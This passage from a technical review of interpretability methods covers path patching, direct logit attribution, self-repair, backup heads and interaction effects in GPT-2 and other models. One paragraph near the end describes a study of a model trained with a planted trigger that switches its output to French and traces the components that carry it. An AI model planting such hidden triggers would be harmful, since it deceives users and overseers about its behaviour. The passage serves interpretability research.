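Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. The linear example becomes

y = a + 2(b + c)

where a, b and c are copies of x for the routes X→Z→Y, X→Z→W→Y and X→W→Y. Giving some copies the changed input and the rest the reference input tests any combination of routes. A transformer has far too many routes to write out like this. If a route can pass through one head or none in each layer, and then through the MLP or around it, GPT-2 small has 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, even without counting token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same replacement input for all the routes they consider unimportant, so their software can calculate shared intermediate results once.

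A hypothesis in this framework lists the routes that matter. The experimenter feeds a different input to all the other routes and checks whether the output stays the same. The score compares the resulting change with the change when no route keeps the original input:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the other routes altered) / (average change with all routes altered)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this approach to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. In the standard account, an induction head gets its keys from a previous token head in the first layer, and its queries and values directly from the tokens. An account scored 0% if it did no better than treating all routes through the two induction heads as unimportant.

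| Routes included | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Plus information about the same tokens that passes through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus information from a few preceding tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus routes from the token to be copied to one induction head's keys | 73.5% |

The last addition came from inspecting the errors, which suggested that one induction head also attends to words that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what comes before them. The standard account was a reasonable outline of the mechanism, but its routes captured less than a third of the effect.

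Like high faithfulness, a high score shows that the listed routes are sufficient on the tested inputs, but not that they are the only ones involved. A list can score highly even if it leaves out routes that cancel each other. If one route adds x and another adds −x, altering either one changes the output, but altering both in the same way does not.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In mediation analysis, the direct effect is the part of the input's effect that bypasses a chosen mediator. Interpretability researchers also use the term for the part of a component's effect on the logits that bypasses later components. The linear network shows the difference when z is the chosen component.

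| Effect of moving x from 0 to 1 | Connections that carry it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The input's direct effect, bypassing z | X→W→Y | 2 |
| The input's indirect effect through z, which is also z's total effect on the output | X→Z→Y and X→Z→W→Y | 3 |
| z's own direct effect on the output | Z→Y | 1 |
| z's own indirect effect on the output | Z→W→Y | 2 |

Ordinary activation patching of z gives 3. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of measurement a component's total effect, whereas *HydraHead* (2026) calls it a direct effect, even though later components can respond to the patch. A reader therefore needs to check which component's effect a paper measures and which intermediate components it holds fixed.

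A head's direct effect on the logits can be calculated without another run of the model. Let a be the head's output at the last position and a* its replacement. Let u be the direction in the final residual stream that determines logit(Mary) − logit(John), including any fixed weights in the final normalisation step, and let s be the number by which that step divides the stream. Then

direct effect = (a − a*) · u / s

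If the replacement is zero, this becomes a · u / s, called direct logit attribution. The attributions of all the components add up to the full logit difference, apart from a constant. A head's output at an earlier position has no direct effect, because another head must carry its information to the last position.

This formula is narrower than Wang and colleagues' test of which heads affect the final residual stream, because it excludes effects that pass through later MLPs. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found that some late heads in a Gemma model had no direct attribution, yet ablating them shifted the model's preference on one type of problem through the MLPs after them. Later attention heads can also amplify or cancel what an earlier head adds. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that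 the direct score may then have the opposite sign from the head's overall effect.

The final normalisation complicates the formula because s depends on the whole stream, including the head's output. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit difference before normalisation, the other components contribute 4, and s is 2. The logit difference is 6/2 = 3, and the formula attributes 2/2 = 1 of it to the head. If removing the head also lowers s to 1.6, the logit difference becomes 4/1.6 = 2.5, a drop of 0.5 rather than 1.

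Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of text. They compared direct logit attribution with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they removed a head's output from the final stream and recalculated s. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 with a constant in place of s, and the gap disappeared because the last step was now linear. These versions predict text nearly as well as the originals, but their internal workings are only similar, so results from them may not transfer exactly.

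Holding s fixed measures how much of the actual logit difference came from the head. Recalculating s measures how much the logit difference would change without the head's contribution to the final stream. The two results can differ by half, so a paper should specify which one it reports.

### The recanting witness

Measuring the effect along X→Z→W→Y required two values of z at once, the changed value to compute w and the reference value to compute y. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like Z a recanting witness. The changed input reaches it by a chosen route, and it then affects the output along both a chosen route and an excluded one. The name compares the variable to a witness who changes their story, because it acts as if the input had changed for one route but not for the other.

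In their medical example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because its direct effect on survival must be calculated as if patients took AZT, and its effect on prescriptions as if they did not.

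Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine such an effect. They construct two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. The table adapts their construction to AZT, with three equally common types of patient in each population.

| Patient type | Population A: pneumonia without AZT | Population A: pneumonia with AZT | Population B: pneumonia without AZT | Population B: pneumonia with AZT |
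|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |

In both populations, one-third of patients have pneumonia without AZT and two-thirds have it with AZT. Suppose pneumonia is always fatal without antibiotics and never fatal with them. If everyone takes AZT, but only those who would have had pneumonia without AZT receive antibiotics, two-thirds of population A die (types 2 and 3), compared with one-third of population B (type 2). A trial that randomises AZT, antibiotics or both gives the same results in both populations, because no trial can observe the same patient with and without AZT.

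Pearl had left open which path-specific effects experiments can identify. Avin and colleagues answer that, if no unmeasured factor influences more than one variable, experiments can identify an effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. Linear models are an exception because the average effects along each arrow are enough to identify the effect. For ordinary direct and indirect effects, the absence of a recanting witness is the often-doubted assumption that the treatment affects no confounder of mediator and outcome, as Ogburn and VanderWeele explain in *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014).

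### Computable effects that depend on the other routes

The residual stream creates recanting witnesses throughout a transformer because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, it carries information from earlier components around any later component that an experimenter might patch. Path patching can still measure the effect along a particular path, because running the model on both prompts gives both values of the sender's activation. It sends one value to the receiver and the other everywhere else.

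The effect measured along a route still depends on the values that other routes carry. In the network with output ReLU(z + 2w − 3), the effect along X→Z→W→Y is 0 when the other routes carry reference values and 2 when they carry changed values. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as flowing exclusively through the patched component, which is true of the change, but the size of the effect also depends on the reference values that reach the output by other routes.

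Repeating path patching with the two prompts exchanged can reveal this dependence, just as comparing noising with denoising does for a whole component.

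## Interactions, backup components and self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component, every later component receives a different residual stream and may produce a different output. These changes can make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The experiment then understates how much the removed component contributed in the intact model. Self-repair is one source of interaction between a component and the rest of the network, and it can cause an important attention head to rank last by measured effect.

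### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

After Wang and colleagues disabled GPT-2 small's three name movers, eight heads outside the other groups had direct effects on the logit difference above a 2% threshold. These are the backup name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the eight behave differently. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names, one raises the logit of the wrong name, and one lowers it.

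In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each attention and MLP layer's effect on the logit of the model's top prediction in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when an activation from another prompt replaces the layer's output and all later layers are recomputed.

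They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also damage later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. To find out why, they compared the direct effects of all the later layers before and after each ablation:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it), summed over later layers

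In one example, ablating attention layer 18 raised the direct effect of attention layer 20 but barely changed those of the other attention layers. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 1 logit would appear to contribute only about 0.3 in an ablation. A layer's direct effect explained the most variance in compensation, 92%, at layer 23 of 32.

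Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour robustness, but they did not test this.

### Erasure and backup

Part of the compensation came from MLP layers that normally lower the top prediction's logit. After an ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the normal behaviour erasure, and use two toy networks to separate it from backup. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is

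y = x + f(x, u)

For erasure, f = −x. For backup, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The four runs of a patching experiment in which u changes from 0 to 1 show how the two differ.

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run (u = 0, x = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising run (u = 0, x = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Noising run (u = 1, x = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run (u = 1, x = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| x's own direct effect, with f held at its clean value | 1 | 1 |
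| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1 |

In both networks, x directly contributes 1, but removing it from the clean run does not change the output. Comparing direct effects with ablations therefore classifies both as self-repair. Denoising distinguishes them because erasure cancels x whatever the input, so there is no interaction, while backup is an OR arrangement with an interaction of −1.

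In the Chinchilla model, most of the response to ablating early layers came from later attention layers. As the ablated layer got deeper, more of the response came from MLPs erasing less, and by layer 23 almost all of it did.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues show that head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, lowers the logits of tokens that earlier components already predict. Ablating the name movers leaves it with less to suppress. The two negative name movers together accounted for 39% of the self-repair after that ablation, while the backup heads responded through a different mechanism.

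### Self-repair on ordinary text

These early results came from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on general text, ablating one attention head at a time in several families of models. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed positive self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

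Some self-repair needs no later component. Removing a head's output can shrink the divisor in the final normalisation, which magnifies everything left in the residual stream. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, this divisor shrank for 91% with resample ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They warn against treating the figure as precise, since they had to cap extreme percentages to obtain it. Normalisation affects logit differences less than individual logits. Magnifying the stream by 2% would add 0.20 to a logit of 10, but only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of 3.56. An experimenter can also hold the normalisation fixed during the ablation.

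Much of the remaining self-repair came from a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase part of a head's output. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons responded on different prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

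More recent work also found that several processes contribute. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed the outputs of ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL. These heads copy information from earlier in the text. The model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs and the rest from copy-suppressing heads and the final normalisation. Some compensation also occurred when the researchers stored the model's weights at low precision and left the retrieval heads running.

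Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that some self-repair is only a side effect of activations that no real input produces. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested a related concern in an image model by comparing ablations with random changes of the same size. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the change. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for language models in general.

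"Backup" may also be a misleading name for some of the heads. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup name movers do move names on ordinary text. When they fed these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began moving names on the indirect-object task too. This fits a hypothesis they call iterative inference, in which each layer improves on the prediction so far, and the first head capable of a task performs it and signals that it is done. The hypothesis does not explain every case, since previous token and induction heads, for example, seem to have no backups.

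### A response that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, a compensating component opposes the ablated component all the time, in proportion to that component's signal. The ablation removes the signal being opposed rather than switching the compensating component on.

An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it sets the signal to only one new value. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually between two matched prompts. They call its strength the dose, λ, which is 1 at the clean value, 0 halfway between the prompts and −1 at the other prompt's value. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

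contribution = baseline + γλ

A component with negative γ counteracts the signal. If its baseline is 0 and γ is −0.5, it contributes −0.5 in the clean model, 0 when the signal is neutral and +0.5 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who saw only the first two values would report half a logit of self-repair, even though the component follows the same rule in all three cases.

In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues then varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers fit a linear relationship, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next largest.

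The evidence for a standing response is good, but the evidence that it is linear is weaker. The held-out doses lay between doses used to fit the line, and on the true-or-false task a quadratic curve predicted them better. The GPT-2 prompts also differ only in that the two names are swapped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions are small for such prompts, so the response could still be nonlinear when the prompts differ more.

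### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their cases to neural networks. In the first, called overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it without the other, so by this definition neither throw caused the breakage. In the second, called pre-emption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives.

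Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, and says that ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup partly compensates for the loss of the first cause. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would certainly have broken otherwise, removing Suzy's throw still leaves the bottle broken, and ablation misses both causes. Real backups seldom compensate fully, which is why ablations find many primary components despite self-repair.

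Pre-emption is easier to investigate because the first search finds one of the components. The experimenter can then ablate it and repeat the search, as Wang and colleagues did. With overdetermination, the first search may find nothing to ablate. Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. Denoising follows the same reasoning, since adding either rock to a scene with no rocks breaks the bottle.

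In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components with similar functions usually add together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since measured a partial case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a date range with a later year. Ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374 logits and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Ablating one component at a time would therefore have found both MLPs but underestimated their joint importance.

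Dependence is also not always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Likewise, the erasure network's output depends on f and f depends on x, but the output does not depend on x. Strong connections between neighbouring components therefore do not guarantee that the first component in a chain affects the output.

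### Interaction as curvature

Backup is only one way for a component's effect to depend on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a general formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that enters the residual stream around it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

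interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

The interaction is therefore zero if the component does not change, if nothing around it changes, or if the later computation is linear over that region. In a one-number example, the score is r², where r is the component's output plus the bypass. If each moves from 0 to 1, the four runs give 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The formula gives the same answer, since the second derivative of r² is 2. If each moves only from 0 to ½, the interaction falls to ½, a quarter as much.

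This is why the results of noising and denoising tend to differ more when the prompts are less alike. The table shows the rank correlation between the pure and total indirect effects across all attention heads.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | GPT-2 small | Larger GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 | |
| Indirect objects | The two names change places | 0.919 | |
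| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 | |
| Later year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (XL) |
| Indirect objects | Three new names | 0.509 | 0.15 (medium) |

The gender-bias prompts differ by only one word, but their correlation is far lower than the one for subject-verb agreement, so counting the changed words can't replace measuring the interaction.

Compiled transformers, which researchers build from known programs to evaluate circuit-finding methods, are a poor test of whether those methods can handle the interactions between components found in trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled transformers and found no measurable interaction in 99. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most components cannot affect how the network uses another component's output.

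### Head 9.9 and the two rankings

On indirect-object prompts with three new names, name mover 9.9 shows how much the direction of patching can matter. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294:

total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction = 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

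In the corrupted run, nothing else supports "Mary", so the head's output makes a large difference. In the clean run, other heads also support "Mary", and the negative name movers counteract them. Name mover 9.6 is a more extreme case. Its pure indirect effect is 1.085, but removing it from the clean run improves the logit difference by 0.473, so noising alone would make it look harmful.

The heads at the start of the circuit show the opposite pattern. The table gives examples, with each head's rank among all 144, from most helpful to most harmful.

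| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
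| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Denoising almost entirely misses the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Their clean activations encode that a name is repeated, but the corrupted run has no "Mary" for the name movers to attend to. Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, because removing any of them from the clean run weakens a signal that later heads use. Noising is less reliable for the name movers and their backups, because the others compensate when one is removed.

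The top 26 heads by total indirect effect include 19 of Wang and colleagues' 26, and the top 26 by pure indirect effect include 14. The two lists together include 23. The other three, 10.7, 11.10 and backup head 11.2, all have large negative effects, so ranking heads by absolute effect would find them.

These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs is larger than the average. A head's rank is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on any one sentence.

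### Interactions between components

Circuit studies usually measure components one at a time and then remove them in groups. For two sets of heads, A and B,

effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this to the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit and the 118 heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its activation from the prompt that had new names.

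| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, replacing all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. It actually lowers it by 3.68, so the cross term is about −2.5, and replacing every head does less damage than replacing only the circuit. Replacing the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit has already been replaced. A faithfulness test measures only the first effect, because it never replaces the circuit.

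A cross term has the opposite sign to a single head's interaction. In the OR network, removing either component alone has no effect and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the cross term is +1 while each component's own interaction is −1. A positive cross term means that each component matters more once the other is removed, as with backups, and a negative one means that it matters less, as when one component depends on the other.

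All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross terms. The largest in magnitude is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. The published circuit predicts this, since the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal that the earlier heads produce.

Four of the backup heads resemble name movers and have negative interactions of their own, which suggests that they should become more important when the name movers are removed. But for three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), removing the name movers changes their effect by less than 0.02. The largest responses come from backup heads that do not resemble name movers. Head 10.2's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2's goes from −0.36 to +0.24. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 also changes sign, from −1.25 to +0.27. A head's own interaction shows that its effect depends on something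 else in the model, but identifying what it depends on requires a joint test.

Removing several components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, and a mismatch does not by itself reveal a mechanism. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that can run some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For layers 7, 11 and 15, the total was 16.32 when removed one at a time and 16.49 when removed together. The adjacent layers clearly interact and the spaced ones hardly do, but this comparison cannot show whether any layer compensates for another.

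### Forcing a name mover's output

Researchers often draw circuit diagrams as if a head's measured effect stays the same when an earlier part of the circuit changes. Kadu and colleagues show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time may be unable to test this assumption.

Take two heads, A and B, whose outputs are single numbers a and b. In the clean run both are 0, and B normally copies A. Two possible rules for the score are

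y = a + b

y = a + b + a(b − a)

Patching A to 1 makes B recompute to 1, and both rules give 2. Patching B to 1 leaves A at 0, and both rules give 1. Patching A to any value keeps b equal to a, and patching B keeps a at 0, so the extra term is zero in both cases. The rules disagree only when the experimenter controls both heads. For example, with A set to 1 and B held at 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0.

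Whether single-head patching misses an interaction completely depends on how B responds to A. Kadu and colleagues prove that when the response is linear and the possible rules are cubic polynomials, single-head patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of rules for two heads, or 71.4% for five. When the response passes through a softmax, as in attention, no polynomial term stays completely hidden. In trained models, the problem is that patching one site gives weak evidence of the interaction. In 171 of their 185 runs on three models, patching both sites made the interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one.

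Their direct test uses four runs. Let Y(u, v) be the score when the experimenter sets A's output to u and B's to v, with 0 standing for each head's clean output. The contrast is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction between A and B is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the example with u = v = 1, the first rule gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and the second gives 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1. Single-head patching normally leaves out the first two terms, because they require the experimenter to set B's output while A is changed.

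Kadu and colleagues paired the four S-inhibition heads with the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and tested 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair on each prompt. In the median run, the typical size of the contrast was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest contrast in each run had a median of 17.4%. In the replication on new prompts, the contrast was below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect for all eight templates. In the first experiment, that range was about six times the typical effect, so 1% of the range would be about 6% of the typical effect.

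Such small contrasts do not conflict with an interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9 or 1.236 for head 8.6. Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output directly, which prevented the S-inhibition head from changing that output, its main role in the circuit. Suppose the name mover's output is b = s × n, where s is 1 if the S-inhibition signal is present and n is 1 if the prompt contains "Mary", and the score is b. If both s and n change from 0 to 1 between prompts, the S-inhibition head has a pure indirect effect of 0, a total indirect effect of 1 and an interaction of 1. But if the experimenter sets b directly, s has no further influence and the four-run contrast is 0. The contrast measures only how the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs, so it excludes the interaction inside the name mover.

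The experiments also differ in scope. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's interaction with everything else that changes between two prompts, while Kadu and colleagues changed only one other head. Kadu and colleagues' result supports treating the two heads' outputs as nearly additive once they are in the residual stream, but not treating a name mover's effect as fixed when an S-inhibition head changes and the name mover can respond.

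Kadu and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory because rounding error meant they could not tell whether the contrast is larger for these pairs than for pairs with no known relationship.

### Removing or reporting the interaction

One response to these problems is to choose a measurement that excludes the interaction. Reporting only the pure indirect effect does this, but it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using very similar prompts also shrinks the interaction, but it misses heads too. When the two names only swap places, the rankings nearly agree, but noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of these is head 5.5, which noising ranks second when the names are new.

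Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the interaction as a separate result. This is better for exploratory work, because a large interaction indicates that the head's effect depends on context, and its sign suggests whether to look for components that substitute for the head or components that work with it. The interaction was easier to interpret in their study because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. In an unfamiliar circuit, the same number could come from a backup component, a shared normalisation step or a mixture of unrelated functions.

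Self-repair is less of a problem when a search only needs to identify which components matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so the search may still find them even if it substantially underestimates their effects. It is more likely to miss components near the cutoff for inclusion and strong heads with nearly complete backup on the prompts studied.

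The number of patched runs rises quickly with the number of components tested together. These figures are for GPT-2 small and one pair of prompts, using noising, and exclude the unpatched runs.

| Test | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| Each of the 144 heads separately | 144 |
| Denoising as well, to obtain each head's interaction | 288 |
| Every pair of heads, in addition to single heads | 10,296 |
| Every set of three heads | 487,344 |
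| Every pair within a 26-head circuit | 325 |
| Every combination of seven groups of heads | 127 |

With 1,000 pairs of prompts, testing every pair of heads takes more than ten million runs, while testing every combination of seven groups takes 127,000. Group tests are practical only after the researcher has sorted the heads by function, and a wrong grouping can hide opposing effects within a group. Kadu and colleagues' test adds two runs for each combination of outputs, so it suits checking a few connections that an explanation depends on.

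A researcher can search for backups with less compute by removing the strongest components together and repeating the single-head sweep. This roughly doubles the compute of the original sweep and would reveal the changes in heads 10.2 and 11.2. To include heads like 9.6 in the set to remove, the researcher would have to choose the set using denoising as well as noising.

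## From locating a component to explaining what it does

Indirect effects, path effects and interactions show whether a component matters, on which prompts and through which connections, but not what information it carries or what it does with that information. Role names such as "duplicate token head" describe what a component does, so they need additional evidence.

### Four claims about a component

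Papers often move between four claims without marking the change.

| Claim | Evidence required | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The component affects the output | Replacing its activation changes the output | The model may manage without it |
| The behaviour depends on it | Replacing its activation in the clean run breaks the behaviour on the prompts of interest | Its output may be the same on every prompt |
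| It carries a particular variable | Swapping its activation between prompts changes the output in the way that variable predicts, and other variables don't predict | An earlier component may have computed the variable |
| It computes a particular function | Its output follows from its inputs by the proposed rule, even when an experimenter changes those inputs | Another rule may pass the same tests |

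In one language model with a planted trigger, a component affects the output, but the behaviour may not depend on it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after three particular Latin words. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored one component at a time. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered about 22% of the preference for French. In preliminary tests, however, disabling that attention did not weaken the switch enough to show that the model relies on it.

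A behaviour can also depend on a component that carries no information about the prompt. For example, later layers may rely on a head whose output is constant. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do carry a variable, but the duplicate token and induction heads compute it earlier by detecting the repeated name.

The claims do not form a strict hierarchy, because a component can carry a variable without the behaviour depending on it. For example, name mover head 9.9 carries the right name, but noising it impairs the behaviour only slightly because other heads support the same name.

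Evidence that a component carries a variable has to come from interventions, because a probe can find variables that the model ignores and miss ones that it uses. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English sentences. In many of the later layers, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, although corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the model from switching to French.

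### Whether patching can establish necessity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using Pearl's three levels of causal question. Association asks whether two things occur together, intervention asks what happens on average when someone changes one of them, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in one particular case. They place activation patching on the level of intervention. On their account, it shows that changing a component is sufficient to shift the output, while necessity is a counterfactual claim that patching cannot establish. They express necessity as a condition on a single prompt x:

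Y(x, 0) ≠ Y(x, M(x))

This means that the output on x would have been different if the component's activation had been zero.

Answering a counterfactual question normally takes three steps. The investigator infers the background factors behind the observed case, changes the variable of interest, and recalculates the outcome with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a model of how the background factors work.

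That argument is right for a patient but too strict for an activation in a transformer. A noising or ablation run uses the same prompt and weights, replaces one activation, and recomputes everything after it. The prompt and weights determine every other activation, so there are no hidden background factors to infer, and the program specifies how the parts interact. One extra run therefore tests the condition above directly. If the model samples its output, the experimenter also has to reuse the random seed.

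Joshi and colleagues' caution still applies to broader claims. A noising run shows that replacing a component's normal value with one particular alternative changes the output on one prompt. It doesn't show that the same holds on other prompts, or that no other set of components could produce the behaviour. The program also doesn't define concepts such as honesty, so a counterfactual about the model's "honesty" needs assumptions that one about head 9.9 doesn't. In practice the disagreement is small, because Joshi and colleagues also recommend running both denoising and noising.

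They also collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level each claim's wording implies with the level its method supports. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used stronger wording than the method supported, for example by saying that a component "encodes" something or by calling a set of components "the circuit". Leaving out cases that were counted only because of such conventional phrases lowered the figure to 47.0%.

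Language models did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The result depends partly on the disputed decision to count all ablations as evidence about interventions only. Joshi and colleagues add that the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording, not how often the findings are wrong.

### How the indirect-object heads got their roles

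Wang and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence to assign roles to heads. They first looked at where each head attends. At "to", the three name movers give an average of 0.59 of their attention to the right name. The more attention a name mover gives that name on a prompt, the more its output raises the name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

Attention shows where a head reads from but not what it writes. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues used the head's weights. They took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that position. They then converted this output into logits:

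logits = U · norm(OVh)

Here h is the stream at the name, V and O are the head's value and output matrices, norm is the final normalisation, and U is the matrix that produces logits. A head passes the test for a name if that name is among the five highest-scoring tokens out of 50,257. The name movers passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the output for the negative name movers, which then passed 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

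The weight test complements patching because it doesn't depend on a particular pair of prompts. It shows what a name mover head would do with any name it attended to. But it leaves out later layers, which may amplify or cancel the head's output, so it cannot replace a measurement of the head's effect.

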